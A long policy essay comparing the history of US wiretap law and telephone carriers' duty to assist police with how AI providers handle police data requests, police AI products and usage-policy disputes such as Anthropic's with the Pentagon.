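# What the history of lawful interception predicts about AI companies that serve the police

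## How wiretaps work and what police want from AI companies

Lawful interception is the capture of a person's communications by authorities who have legal permission for it, with help from the company that runs the network. The most familiar example is the police wiretap on a telephone line. American telephone companies opposed wiretapping in the 1920s, but since 1994 federal law has required them to design their networks so that police can do it. Police now also deal with companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Detectives ask these companies for records of what suspects typed into a chatbot, and police departments buy products that run on the companies' models. How much the history of telephone companies can tell us about AI companies depends on which of these two dealings we are considering.

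### Wiretap orders and pen registers

In the United States, a wiretap begins with an application to a judge. The rules date from 1968, when Congress passed Title III of a large crime bill in response to a Supreme Court ruling that an existing eavesdropping law was unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Title III banned wiretapping except under a court order or with the consent of someone in the conversation.

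An investigator applies for a wiretap in writing and under oath, and the judge hears only the government's side. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, the judge must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact, to believe that a particular person is committing a listed offence and that the tap will pick up communications about it. The telephone line must also be linked to the suspect or the crime. Ordinary methods of investigation must have failed, look unlikely to work, or be too dangerous. The order names the target (if police know who it is), the line, the type of communication they may capture, the offence and the agency. It lasts at most thirty days, and investigators must go back to the judge if they want longer.

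This procedure is demanding, and police use it sparingly. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* (2026), and in about half of the applications the most serious offence was a drug crime. The report excludes taps under the separate foreign intelligence statute.

It is much easier to get permission to record the numbers a telephone dials than to listen to its calls. A pen register captures the numbers of outgoing calls, and a trap and trace device captures the numbers of incoming ones, much as caller ID does. Neither picks up what anyone says. Under the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), the applicant only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The court must then issue the order, which lasts up to sixty days. The judge does not have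 to find probable cause, and the crime need not be on any list.

The law gives far more protection to what people say than to whom they call. This distinction was easy to draw on analogue telephones. Digital networks break a message into packets, each carrying part of the content and a header with its origin and destination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, this has made the distinction less clear.

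### Who takes part in a wiretap

A court authorises a wiretap, and the police listen to it with help from the carrier, the company that transmits the suspect's communications. At the police's request, the judge orders the carrier to supply all the information, facilities and technical help needed for the tap without alerting the customer. The police pay the carrier's reasonable expenses. In federal practice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*, the telephone company receives its own redacted order, separate from the one that authorises the agents.

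Equipment vendors make the switches and software that carriers run. Their engineers decide whether a switch can single out one customer's calls and pass a copy to the police, but vendors play no part in choosing targets or in the day-to-day running of taps. Until the 1990s, vendors and carriers largely settled between themselves whether to include this capability. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to have it and to consult manufacturers about the equipment for it. A capability that a company designs into a product in advance, instead of arranging help case by case, is usually called built-in access. It does not let police switch on a tap at will, because a tap on a carrier's premises still requires a court order and action by one of the carrier's own staff.

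### How an AI model reaches a police department

A police officer who uses an AI product may never deal with the company that made the model inside it. The AI provider develops the model and sells access. A cloud host may run the model in its own data centres and rent it out, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's. An integrator builds a product on the model and sells it to the police customer, the agency that uses it. An integrator or a police department can also buy access directly from the provider.

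Draft One, a program that writes first drafts of police reports, shows the full chain. Its integrator is Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024) says that Axon built a prototype in early 2023 on Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, tried it with a few agencies and released the complete product in April 2024. The software transcribes body camera audio and turns it into a narrative that the officer must review and sign. In *Reporting Live*, an interview with the trade site Officer.com, Axon described the product as having two parts, a language model from OpenAI and what Axon had built itself.

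Police mostly want AI to save them time. Axon and Microsoft say officers spend up to 40% of their shifts writing reports. In a survey by Cellebrite, which sells software for extracting data from phones, nearly 70% of investigators said they lacked the time to review all the digital evidence in their cases. Both figures come from companies with products to sell, but police have the same complaint. In Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026), Sean Case, the police chief of Anchorage, Alaska, said his department screens out some cases because it has nobody to work on them.

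### How usage policies bind the chain

A usage policy is a provider's published set of rules on what people may do with its models. It binds customers because they accept it as a condition of access, not because a legislature passed it. Since a model can pass through several parties, the provider needs some way to make its rules apply to each of them.

Anthropic does this by defining its users broadly. Its *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers, customers who come through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. A detective using such a product is therefore bound by the policy even if they don't know it contains Claude. OpenAI has relied on the companies that build applications with its models. Under its *Business Terms*, such a company is responsible for everyone who uses the model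 through its application, and may not let them break OpenAI's policies. If end users break the policies repeatedly or seriously, OpenAI can cut off the end user, the company or both.

The cloud host may add its own rules. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services covers customers and the applications they build, and forbids facial recognition by or for state or local police departments in the United States. Customers who use Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud must follow the host's policies too.

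OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their policies in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using its services for law enforcement purposes without its review and approval. Anthropic bans a number of police uses outright but reserves the right to agree to different terms with some government customers. Its revised policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

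How well a rule of this kind works depends on how much the provider knows about its customers' use of the model. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, offering Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud does not in itself give Anthropic access to customers' prompts or the model's replies, though the company reserves the right to review use of models it designates. So a provider can prohibit a police use that it cannot observe. Carriers are in a different position, because a tap on their premises requires one of their own employees to act.

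### Source of evidence, supplier of tools

An AI company can be a source of evidence about its own users, or it can supply a tool that police use on evidence they already have. Arguments about "AI companies helping the police" often treat these two roles as one.

An AI company that supplies evidence is in a position close to that of a carrier. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for a user's data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how it came about. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the anonymous administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and answers. Investigators used these to obtain a warrant for the account behind them, and OpenAI gave them a spreadsheet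 of data. The FBI has since used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) points out that the agents in that case already knew whose account they wanted.

A phone call is gone once the callers hang up, so police have to wiretap it as it happens. A chatbot company often keeps the conversation, so police can ask for it afterwards. Different rules also apply. Stevens and Doyle (2012), in *Privacy*, divide the federal law into three parts: Title III on wiretapping, the Stored Communications Act on messages and records that a company holds, and the pen register rules. Pfefferkorn argues that a user's prompts and the model's replies are both "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, so police need a warrant to get them. Courts have had little occasion to decide the point, but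 the federal government has acted as if this were so in the two publicly known cases.

AI providers may hold account details, prompts, whole conversation histories and things the system has inferred about the user, according to a discussion among technology companies and civil society groups reported in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026). AI agents connected to someone's email or browser can access much more. A government can obtain only what the company has kept and can tie to a particular person, so the company's decisions about data retention affect what police can get.

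OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Much like telephone law, it separates non-content requests, such as subpoenas for a name, email address or payment details, from content requests, such as search warrants for the user's inputs and the model's outputs. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests and disclosed data in 146 cases, and it received 75 content requests and disclosed data in 62. The total of 299 requests is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it has grown quickly from 71 in the same period a year earlier.

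AI companies also sell police tools for analyzing evidence. In Anchorage, detectives load entire case files, including scanned records that are decades old, into a tool called Closure, which the city has under a five-year, $375,000 contract. Case told Axios that a detective new to an investigation can get up to speed in hours instead of weeks. Oklahoma City detectives use a rival product, Longeye, on recorded jail calls and financial documents. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, which carries Washington Post reporting, one of them estimated that she spent about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' calls before Longeye and under five with it. These are users' impressions, and courts have yet to decide most of the cases in which police have used the tool.

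Police departments chose to buy products from Closure and Longeye, and the companies chose to sell them. No judge ordered either company to help. Title III does not apply because the detectives are using the products to speed up their reading of material that they or the jail had already collected, not to intercept anything. The suspect is not the company's customer and may never have heard of it. If the company turned the police away, they would still have the evidence but would need to find another tool or read it themselves. When a carrier or chatbot company refuses, the police may be unable to get the evidence. The closest counterpart to these suppliers in wiretapping is the equipment vendor, but the comparison is loose because vendors sold their switches to telephone companies rather than to the police.

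An AI company can both give police its users' data and supply the tools police use. OpenAI handed over a ChatGPT user's data under a warrant, and its model drafts police reports inside Axon's product. User data and AI tools can also be combined in a single investigation. Detectives feed the new tools data that social media companies have returned under warrants, among other material. There is no technical reason they couldn't add a chatbot's logs, in which case one company's model would summarise what another company's users typed.

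### Timeline

- 1928: The Supreme Court rules in *Olmstead v. United States* that wiretapping is not a search under the Constitution.
- 1934: Congress bans intercepting and divulging telephone calls.
- 1968: Congress passes Title III, which allows wiretaps under a special court order.
- 1994: Congress passes CALEA, which requires carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps.
- 2005: The Federal Communications Commission extends CALEA to broadband and many internet telephone services.
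- 2025: Forbes reports the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data.
- 2026: OpenAI begins to require its own approval for law enforcement uses of its models.

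## Three predictions drawn from the history

Telephone companies first opposed wiretaps, and the law later required them to assist. That history suggests at least three futures for companies that sell AI models to police. Legislators may eventually force AI providers to help, as they forced telephone companies. Police may simply buy the help they want, making a law unnecessary. Or the comparison may fail, because selling tools to police is different from carrying suspects' calls.

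Nobody seems to have published a full version of any of these predictions. The closest comparison is National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), which runs from a 1993 plan for government-readable encryption to this year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon but does not cover wiretap law or CALEA. The links to telephone history in the three arguments are therefore reconstructions. Officials, lawyers and executives endorse individual steps of these arguments, mostly in debates about the Pentagon.

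In that dispute the Pentagon wanted an all-lawful-uses term, a contract term that lets a government buyer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Police agencies have had a similar quarrel with Anthropic on a smaller scale. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the company had turned down federal law enforcement contractors who wanted to use Claude for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Soldiers and police work under different laws, so the Pentagon dispute is only a rough guide to what will happen with police.

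### Repetition

Congress imposed the carriers' duty in stages. Title III allowed wiretaps in 1968 but did not require carriers to help. In 1970 an appeals court held that judges therefore could not order a telephone company to assist, and Congress gave them that power within months. Case-by-case help was then enough until new equipment threatened to make some taps impossible. Congress responded with CALEA, which required carriers to build in access. Each time, police depended on private companies, it became clear that they could not count on the companies' help, and Congress passed a law to secure it.

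An AI provider could end up in the carrier's position. Detectives come to rely on a model to review jail calls and old case files. Then, in an investigation the public cares about, the provider's usage policy forbids something that the law permits. The police chief tells legislators that a software company's rules are protecting a murderer and that no judge can override them. Legislators then write a law that gives judges that power. On this account, a usage policy can last only as long as it rarely blocks lawful police work.

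Some commentators have made parts of this argument. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Congress could decide what companies must, or must not, build into AI systems they sell to the government. The rules he wants Congress to set could restrain the military as easily as the companies, and he does not predict a duty to assist. According to National Law Review, the government has used a stronger tool in each confrontation with technology companies: a regulatory proposal in the 1990s, a court order against Apple in 2016, and in 2026 a threat to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry, against Anthropic.

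The same episodes are also evidence that the history may not repeat. The 1990s proposal was the Clipper Chip, a government-designed encryption chip with spare keys that federal agencies could obtain. It was effectively dead by 1996. The FBI dropped its case against Apple, which had refused to write software to break into a locked iPhone. Neither fight imposed a legal duty on companies, though Congress did impose one through CALEA, which it passed during the Clipper controversy.

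One plausible reason for the difference is that CALEA preserved something police already had, the ability to tap a line with a court order, while Clipper would have given them something new. If legislators are more willing to protect existing access than to create it, requiring AI companies to supply police with capable models would be a large step, because police have never had a right to one. But police already get chatbot users' conversations with a warrant. If providers stopped keeping those conversations, or encrypted them so that their own staff couldn't read them, police would lose access they had come to expect, and legislators would be most likely to respond with a law like CALEA.

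Twenty-six years passed between Title III and CALEA, so the absence of a law in the next few years would prove little. The steps towards one are easier to observe. If repetition is right:

- After a provider's refusal holds up an investigation, police organisations or the Justice Department will ask legislators for a duty to assist, even if they also change supplier.
- Within ten to fifteen years, Congress or a large state will require AI providers to serve police, or to keep users' conversations in a form that police can obtain with a warrant.

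A run of well-publicised refusals that led to no serious bill would count heavily against it.

### Purchase without a mandate

Police have no reason to spend years lobbying for a law that requires AI companies to help them, because they can switch to a competitor if one refuses. A detective who wants a summary of hundreds of jail calls can use any model that is good enough, whereas police had nobody else to ask if a suspect's carrier refused to tap the line.

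Most of the evidence for this view comes from the Pentagon dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a February meeting that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. Others were indeed willing, including Elon Musk's company xAI, which agreed to a term allowing all lawful uses. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* treats the terms rivals would accept as more important than Anthropic's refusal.

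OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's blacklisting and announced limits much like Anthropic's. Rozenshtein and Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, read the published contract language and concluded that these limits only restate what the law and Pentagon policies already require. Rozenshtein had predicted something like this ten days earlier, writing that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from another company.

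A usage policy sets conditions on access, but a large enough customer can set those conditions itself. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Competition could weaken the remaining limits. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) notes that Anthropic has already loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, and that one of its executives attributed the change partly to competitors' actions. He expects shareholders to add to the pressure now that the company has filed to go public.

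Telephone history gives this view little direct support, because carriers did not sell tools to police. Two other cases are better precedents. The FBI ended its fight with Apple over a locked iPhone by buying a tool from another company that could open it. Government agencies can also buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, a practice that Anthropic's chief executive complained about in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In both cases the government paid for something that it might otherwise have needed a court order to get.

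All of this depends on rivals having something comparable to sell. In September 2025 officials told Albergotti that in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, which made Anthropic's refusals a nuisance. By March 2026 both xAI and OpenAI had agreed to classified work. They agreed quickly, but the Pentagon awards AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A city police department usually buys a finished product from an integrator that has already accepted the provider's policy, and it cannot rewrite the terms itself. An all-lawful-uses term would have to reach it through the integrator or through a federal contract that local agencies can join.

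The market has not moved entirely in this direction either. In November 2026 OpenAI's policy required its approval for law enforcement uses, months after it had agreed to work with the Pentagon. A company that requires approval can still approve everything, though, so we can't tell from the rule whether OpenAI will turn police away. If the purchase view is right:

- All-lawful-uses terms will spread from the Pentagon to police contracts, and providers with stricter policies will relax them for government customers.
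- An agency that one provider turns away will have a comparable product from another within months.
- Legislators will not impose a duty to supply police, because police won't need one.

The view fails if the leading providers settle on the same limits and police have to go without.

### A seller of tools is not a telephone company

The carriers' duty to help the police rested on facts that are missing when a company sells software. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI with a pen register, partly because the company was a regulated utility, the suspects were using its lines, and the FBI could not do the job without it. An AI provider whose model summarises case files is not a public utility. The suspect need not be its customer, and the police already have the evidence.

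Without a special duty, ordinary freedom of contract applies. Wittes (2026), editor of the legal publication Lawfare, writes in *The Situation* that part of the Anthropic case should be simple. In his view, a company may decide which uses it will sell its product for, and a government that dislikes the terms can use another product. Rozenshtein agrees that neither side should be able to conscript the other. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, comes closest to comparing AI providers with telephone companies. She observes that American surveillance law compels telecom providers to help target foreigners abroad, while companies can generally refuse defence work or attach conditions to it. She describes the Defense Production Act as an exception for times of crisis.

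A court would also have to consider whether it was ordering the company to sell its AI or to remove the safety controls built into it. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) draw this distinction in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. They argue that because developers train many of those controls into the model, removing them produces a different system.

One objection to the difference view is that CALEA also made carriers and their suppliers redesign products. Defenders of the view can reply that carriers redesigned equipment that passed on other people's words, while an AI company chooses how its model will respond. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that these choices are expression and that forcing a company to remove guardrails therefore violates the First Amendment. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. The argument is also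 weaker where a limit exists only in the contract, because the government can say it wants the same model on different terms.

The government can punish a refusal without creating a duty to sell. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California court's order, ruled in August that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. If the appeals ruling stands, a company may have a legal right to refuse but find that refusing is very expensive.

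A provider may also be unable to enforce the limits it keeps. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the department used Claude. Local police use raises a similar problem. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, interviewed Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, who doubted that Anthropic could monitor for mass surveillance. What would it do, she asked, if it discovered that Claude was running inside 90% of the country's licence plate readers? A ban that police ignore can look just like a ban that works, so published policies are poor evidence that the difference view is correct. If it is:

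- Five years from now at least one leading provider will still refuse some lawful police use and will still have government customers.
- Courts will enforce warrants for chatbot users' data but reject orders that would make a provider adapt its model for police.
- Contracts, audits and court records will show police actually avoiding the uses that providers prohibit.

An appeals court decision forcing a provider to supply or modify a model would seriously weaken this view, as would the quiet disappearance of the limits.

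### Who should decide what police may do with AI

Whether providers should keep their limits is a separate question from whether they can. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the government's case in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies work out the regulations, so a company that adds its own rules is taking a decision that belongs to elected government. Michael said he did want guardrails, but ones suited to military work.

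An official who spoke to Albergotti made the same complaint about policing, saying that Anthropic was in effect passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Albergotti adds that government buyers expect software to come without such conditions on its use, so an agency with Microsoft Office can use Excel to track weapons or pencils.

Rozenshtein's argument does not rely on sympathy for the Trump administration. He says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. He also asks readers to imagine xAI refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a later president. People who cheer Anthropic's limits might feel differently about those refusals.

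That example shows only that a government should be able to leave a supplier, which Amodei accepts. He wrote that the Pentagon was entitled to choose contractors who shared its vision, and he offered to help it move to another contractor. The disagreement is about a government that wants to keep buying from a company but won't accept terms stricter than the law.

Amodei's answer is that the law has not caught up with AI. Each record an agency buys about a person may be harmless, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Until now, the cost of human labour has limited surveillance as much as the law has. Rostoum of CEPA gives the example of a rare linguist who understands every Arabic dialect. An agency would save that linguist for its most important targets, but could use an AI system with the same skill on everybody.

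*All Lawful Use*, by anonymous contributors to Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about text messages. Officials could never read a month of them to find those about a particular dissident, and people can evade a search for the dissident's name by not using it. An AI model could find those messages by their meaning. EFF concludes that a company may reasonably insist on its own guardrails while Congress fails to act. It adds that nobody, including the technology companies, wants companies to have this job.

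Michael's argument is strongest where legislators have considered a practice and allowed it, and much weaker where a practice is lawful only because no legislature foresaw it. Some of the limits are not laws. Rozenshtein and Wittes point out that the safeguard on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract depends on a Pentagon directive that Hegseth can rewrite. The Pentagon had also agreed to Anthropic's restrictions before it objected to them, so officials of an elected government had already accepted the terms.

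Police departments answer to mayors, councils and state legislatures as well as to the courts. A city has a good case against a San Francisco company that forbids a surveillance tool if its council has debated the tool and voted for it, but a poor one if the police never told the council about it.

Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons but thinks the company should not be the one setting them, because a new chief executive could quietly drop them. He also worries that limits set by companies make legal limits less likely. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 after a Senate investigation exposed domestic spying, and he doubts it would have acted without the outrage that followed. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about the Pentagon's plans.

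He is probably right about limits that nobody contests. But when the two sides' dispute became public, it prompted proposals for legislation. One of them, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), would require Congress to approve advanced AI before the executive branch uses it in the functions most open to abuse.

Wittes supports Anthropic's right to set limits, and its lawsuit, but thinks it drew the limits badly. He points out that "mass surveillance" is not a category in American law. The term covers filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and matching their faces against pictures of known terrorists, which is legal, as well as intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants, which is flagrantly illegal. Since the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, Anthropic must have meant to rule out some lawful surveillance, and Wittes could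 not tell which.

He suggests that the company restrict collecting data but not analyzing data the government already has. The limit should cover only covert collection, but extend beyond communications to things like satellite images. Roughly, Claude should not help gather bulk data on Americans secretly and without legal process.

These changes would make the rule clearer, but it would no longer cover much of what worries Amodei. In his example, the government buys the records first and then uses AI to process them. Wittes's definition counts that processing as analysis, so the rule would allow it, along with nearly everything police now do with Longeye and Closure. If the main danger of AI surveillance is that machines can make sense of data that people never had time to read, a rule about collection would not address it.

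Wittes's complaint about vagueness still applies to police. Albergotti found that Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, and officials suspected the company of enforcing its policy according to its politics. Police can't follow a rule, or fairly criticise it, if they don't know what it forbids.

### Where the predictions part

| | Repetition | Purchase | Difference |
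|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute creates a duty to assist | Contract terms are enough | Courts can compel user records but not tools |
| Technology | Police depend on help that only the provider can give | Models are interchangeable | Altering a model means making a different product |
| Money | Government and companies argue over who pays for a required service | Sales to government wear down limits | Providers can afford to lose police customers |
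| Power to refuse | Ends when legislators act | Survives but has little effect | Survives and prevents some uses |
| Checks on abuse | Court orders and reporting can come with the duty | Police choose the tool and the terms | The provider's limits add a check |

Purchase and difference both imply that Congress will leave suppliers of AI tools alone, so we can't learn from inaction in Congress which is right. We would need to know whether police have gone without something because a provider refused to supply it. That depends largely on technology. One company's refusal matters little if several companies sell models good enough for police work, but much more if one model is far ahead of the others or if most providers refuse together.

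Financial incentives could strengthen or weaken a provider's limits on police use. Police budgets are small compared with what businesses spend on AI, so a provider can afford to give up that revenue, but it also has little incentive to pay people to check what police are doing with its model. A provider could easily end up with strict rules and no enforcement, which would give police the uses they wanted without a mandate or an all-lawful-uses term.

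If the history repeats and AI companies come under a legal duty to help the police, the checks on police might be stronger than if departments simply buy AI tools. When Congress allowed wiretaps, it attached strict conditions, including public reports, and the carriers' duty to help became part of that system. Those conditions do not apply when a police department buys an AI tool. Someone whose main concern is police abuse could therefore reasonably prefer a legal duty with strict conditions to a market in which police can go to another seller when one company refuses.

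## How the law made telephone companies help with wiretaps

The prediction that AI companies will follow the telephone companies assumes that the law made carriers help the police. But Congress may have only written into law what carriers had been doing quietly for decades. If so, the history is a weaker guide to what legislators do when companies refuse. The court cases offer a fairly good test, because the carriers' lawyers had to tell judges what the companies would and would not do for police voluntarily.

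### The companies' brief in Olmstead

In *Olmstead*, federal agents enforcing Prohibition tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, and his associates, and prosecutors used the agents' notes to convict them. The agents attached the wires themselves, in the streets and in the basement of an office building, and needed nothing from the telephone company.

Even so, AT&T, two other telephone companies and a trade association asked the Supreme Court to rule for the bootleggers. Few people know about their brief, according to *Communications network providers opposed government surveillance—in 1928*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In *Motion of counsel for The Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Rupp, Bracelen and colleagues argued that a telephone system exists to let two people at a distance talk as privately as they could in one of their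 homes. They said the company in effect hands the line over to the callers during a call, so anyone who taps it violates both the callers' property rights and the company's. They compared a call to a letter in the post, which the Court had already protected, and saw no reason to treat a message differently because it travelled by wire.

They also pointed out that the Bell System connected more than eighteen million telephones, and that an agent who tapped one of them would hear everyone its owner spoke to. Compared with that, they wrote, the general warrants of colonial times were "the puniest instruments of tyranny and oppression." They counted twenty-eight states that made wiretapping a crime, though according to their own footnotes five of those laws covered only telegraph messages.

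The brief is good evidence that carriers regarded privacy as part of what they sold, but it doesn't show how they would have answered a detective who came with a court order. The agents had no warrant, and the lawyers thought the nature of a wiretap made one impossible. Several of the state secrecy laws they listed, including New York's and California's, allowed companies to disclose messages when a court ordered it.

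In *Olmstead et al. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the bootleggers. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had not made a search, because they had entered nobody's house and had taken nothing but the sound of voices. He added that Congress could protect telephone calls by making intercepted ones inadmissible in federal trials.

### The ban of 1934

Congress did roughly what Taft suggested. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 barred anyone not authorised by the sender from intercepting a message and divulging it. The drafters took the wording from a 1927 law on radio, which the telephone companies' lawyers had reprinted at the back of their brief.

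In *Nardone* (1937) the Supreme Court applied the ban to federal agents. Until then the Justice Department had allowed wiretaps in a limited set of serious cases, such as kidnapping, espionage and the hunt for "desperate" criminals, according to a history printed in the hearings of the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in the 1970s. The department got around the ruling by deciding that an agent broke the law only if he divulged what he had heard to outsiders, so agents could go on listening as long as nobody took the results to court. The Supreme Court never decided whether this reading was correct, as the subcommittee chairman noted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance* (1974). Congress held at least sixteen sets of hearings on wiretapping between 1934 and 1967 without passing a comprehensive law.

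The law therefore discouraged carriers from helping the police, at least openly. No federal statute let a judge approve a tap, so federal judges had no approved taps that they could order a company to help with. A company that volunteered risked breaking section 605 itself. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that the ban covered even pen registers.

In public, the telephone companies said they protected their customers' privacy. John Hanselman, an AT&T executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in *Wiretapping, Eavesdropping, and the Bill of Rights* (1958) that customers could generally assume nobody was tapping their telephones. He described guarded buildings and the secrecy statements that the company asked most operators and line staff to sign. He said that anything that damaged public confidence in telephone privacy would be "a serious blow" to the industry and to the country.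 The senators did not ask him whether AT&T ever helped the government tap a line, and he didn't bring it up.

### Katz and Title III

In 1967 the Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead*. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth to record Charles Katz placing bets, and the Court held that the Constitution protected his conversation even though nobody had entered the booth. Earlier that year, in *Berger*, it had condemned lengthy and indiscriminate eavesdropping. But in *Katz* the justices indicated that they would accept a short, narrow tap that a judge had approved in advance, according to the law journal article *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997). After the two rulings, it was fairly clear to Congress what kind of wiretap law would survive.

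Title III followed in 1968. It let investigators use wiretap evidence in criminal trials, which section 605 had prevented, and it limited taps to a list of 26 offences under the strict conditions already described. Congress had considered privacy and proof in detail, but it included no rule on what a telephone company had to do when it received a wiretap order.

### A refusal in Nevada

The omission mattered almost at once. FBI agents wanted to tap several telephones in Nevada, and the government asked the Central Telephone Company whether it would consent to an order requiring its help. The company replied that it would not cooperate voluntarily. The government applied for the order anyway, and a federal judge denied it, holding that Title III gave him no power to compel a carrier. He added that if the company chose to comply with such an order, it and its staff could be prosecuted under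 Nevada's wiretapping law. Refusing was therefore the safe course for the company, regardless of its executives' views on privacy.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Application of the United States for Relief* (1970), upheld that decision. The government's lawyers conceded that Title III did not mention a power to make telephone companies help, but argued that the power to authorise taps was worthless without it. They also relied on the *posse comitatus*, the old rule that lets officers call on citizens to help catch criminals, and on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to give effect to their other orders.

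The three judges rejected all of this. They reasoned that Congress had legislated on wiretapping in such detail that its silence about carriers was probably deliberate. Title III also touched a constitutional right, so in their view courts should read it narrowly. The law was still useful without a power to compel carriers, because people had often tapped lines without the telephone company's help or knowledge. Congress might have meant to allow only the taps that agents could manage alone or with a willing company. The judges thought the posse was a poor comparison, since the FBI was investigating suspects, not chasing a known criminal. If the government needed a right to compel carriers, the court concluded, "it should address its plea to Congress."

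Congress gave the government what it needed the same year, with an amendment that requires a judge who approves a tap to order the carrier to help if the investigator asks. The duty also applies to landlords, custodians and any "other person" whose help is needed for the tap. In return, the companies got payment and protection from lawsuits. By the 1994 edition of the U.S. Code, the wording had changed from "communication common carrier" to "provider of wire or electronic communication service", which extended the duty to companies that carried email.

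Congress was apparently considering the amendment before the Ninth Circuit ruled, although the usual account, which the Supreme Court later largely repeated, is that the ruling provoked it. The one piece of legislative history that the justices cited, a speech by Senator John McClellan, dates from 1969. The order of events still supports the view that law mattered, because a company refused to help, judges found that it was entitled to refuse, and Congress then took that entitlement away.

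### The New York Telephone case

The amendment covered wiretaps but not pen registers. That gap led to the case that still governs how far a court can go in ordering a company to help when no specific statute requires it.

In March 1976 FBI agents were investigating a gambling business at 220 East 14th Street in Manhattan. A judge found probable cause to believe that the gamblers were using two telephones there and authorised pen registers on both for up to twenty days. He ordered the New York Telephone Company to help, at its usual rates. The company told the agents which wires to look for, but it refused to lease them a spare line, which would have let them put the recording device somewhere out of sight. It suggested that they string their own cables from the building. The agents searched for four days but found nowhere to do that without alerting the gamblers, who were known to watch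 for surveillance. The company provided the line in April, after failing to get the order suspended, and continued its appeal.

It won in the appeals court, where a majority feared a dangerous precedent for forcing "unwilling aid on private third parties." The Supreme Court, in *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977), reversed that ruling by five votes to four. Justice Byron White's majority opinion relied on the All Writs Act. He wrote that the Act reaches people who have done nothing wrong and have not tried to obstruct anything, if they are in a position to frustrate a court's order. But he accepted that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens, and he gave reasons why this order was acceptable:

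- The company was not too far removed from the matter. A judge had found probable cause to believe that criminals were using its own lines, continuously, to commit the crime.
- The order was not burdensome. The work took minimal effort, did not disrupt the company's operations, and the FBI would pay for it.
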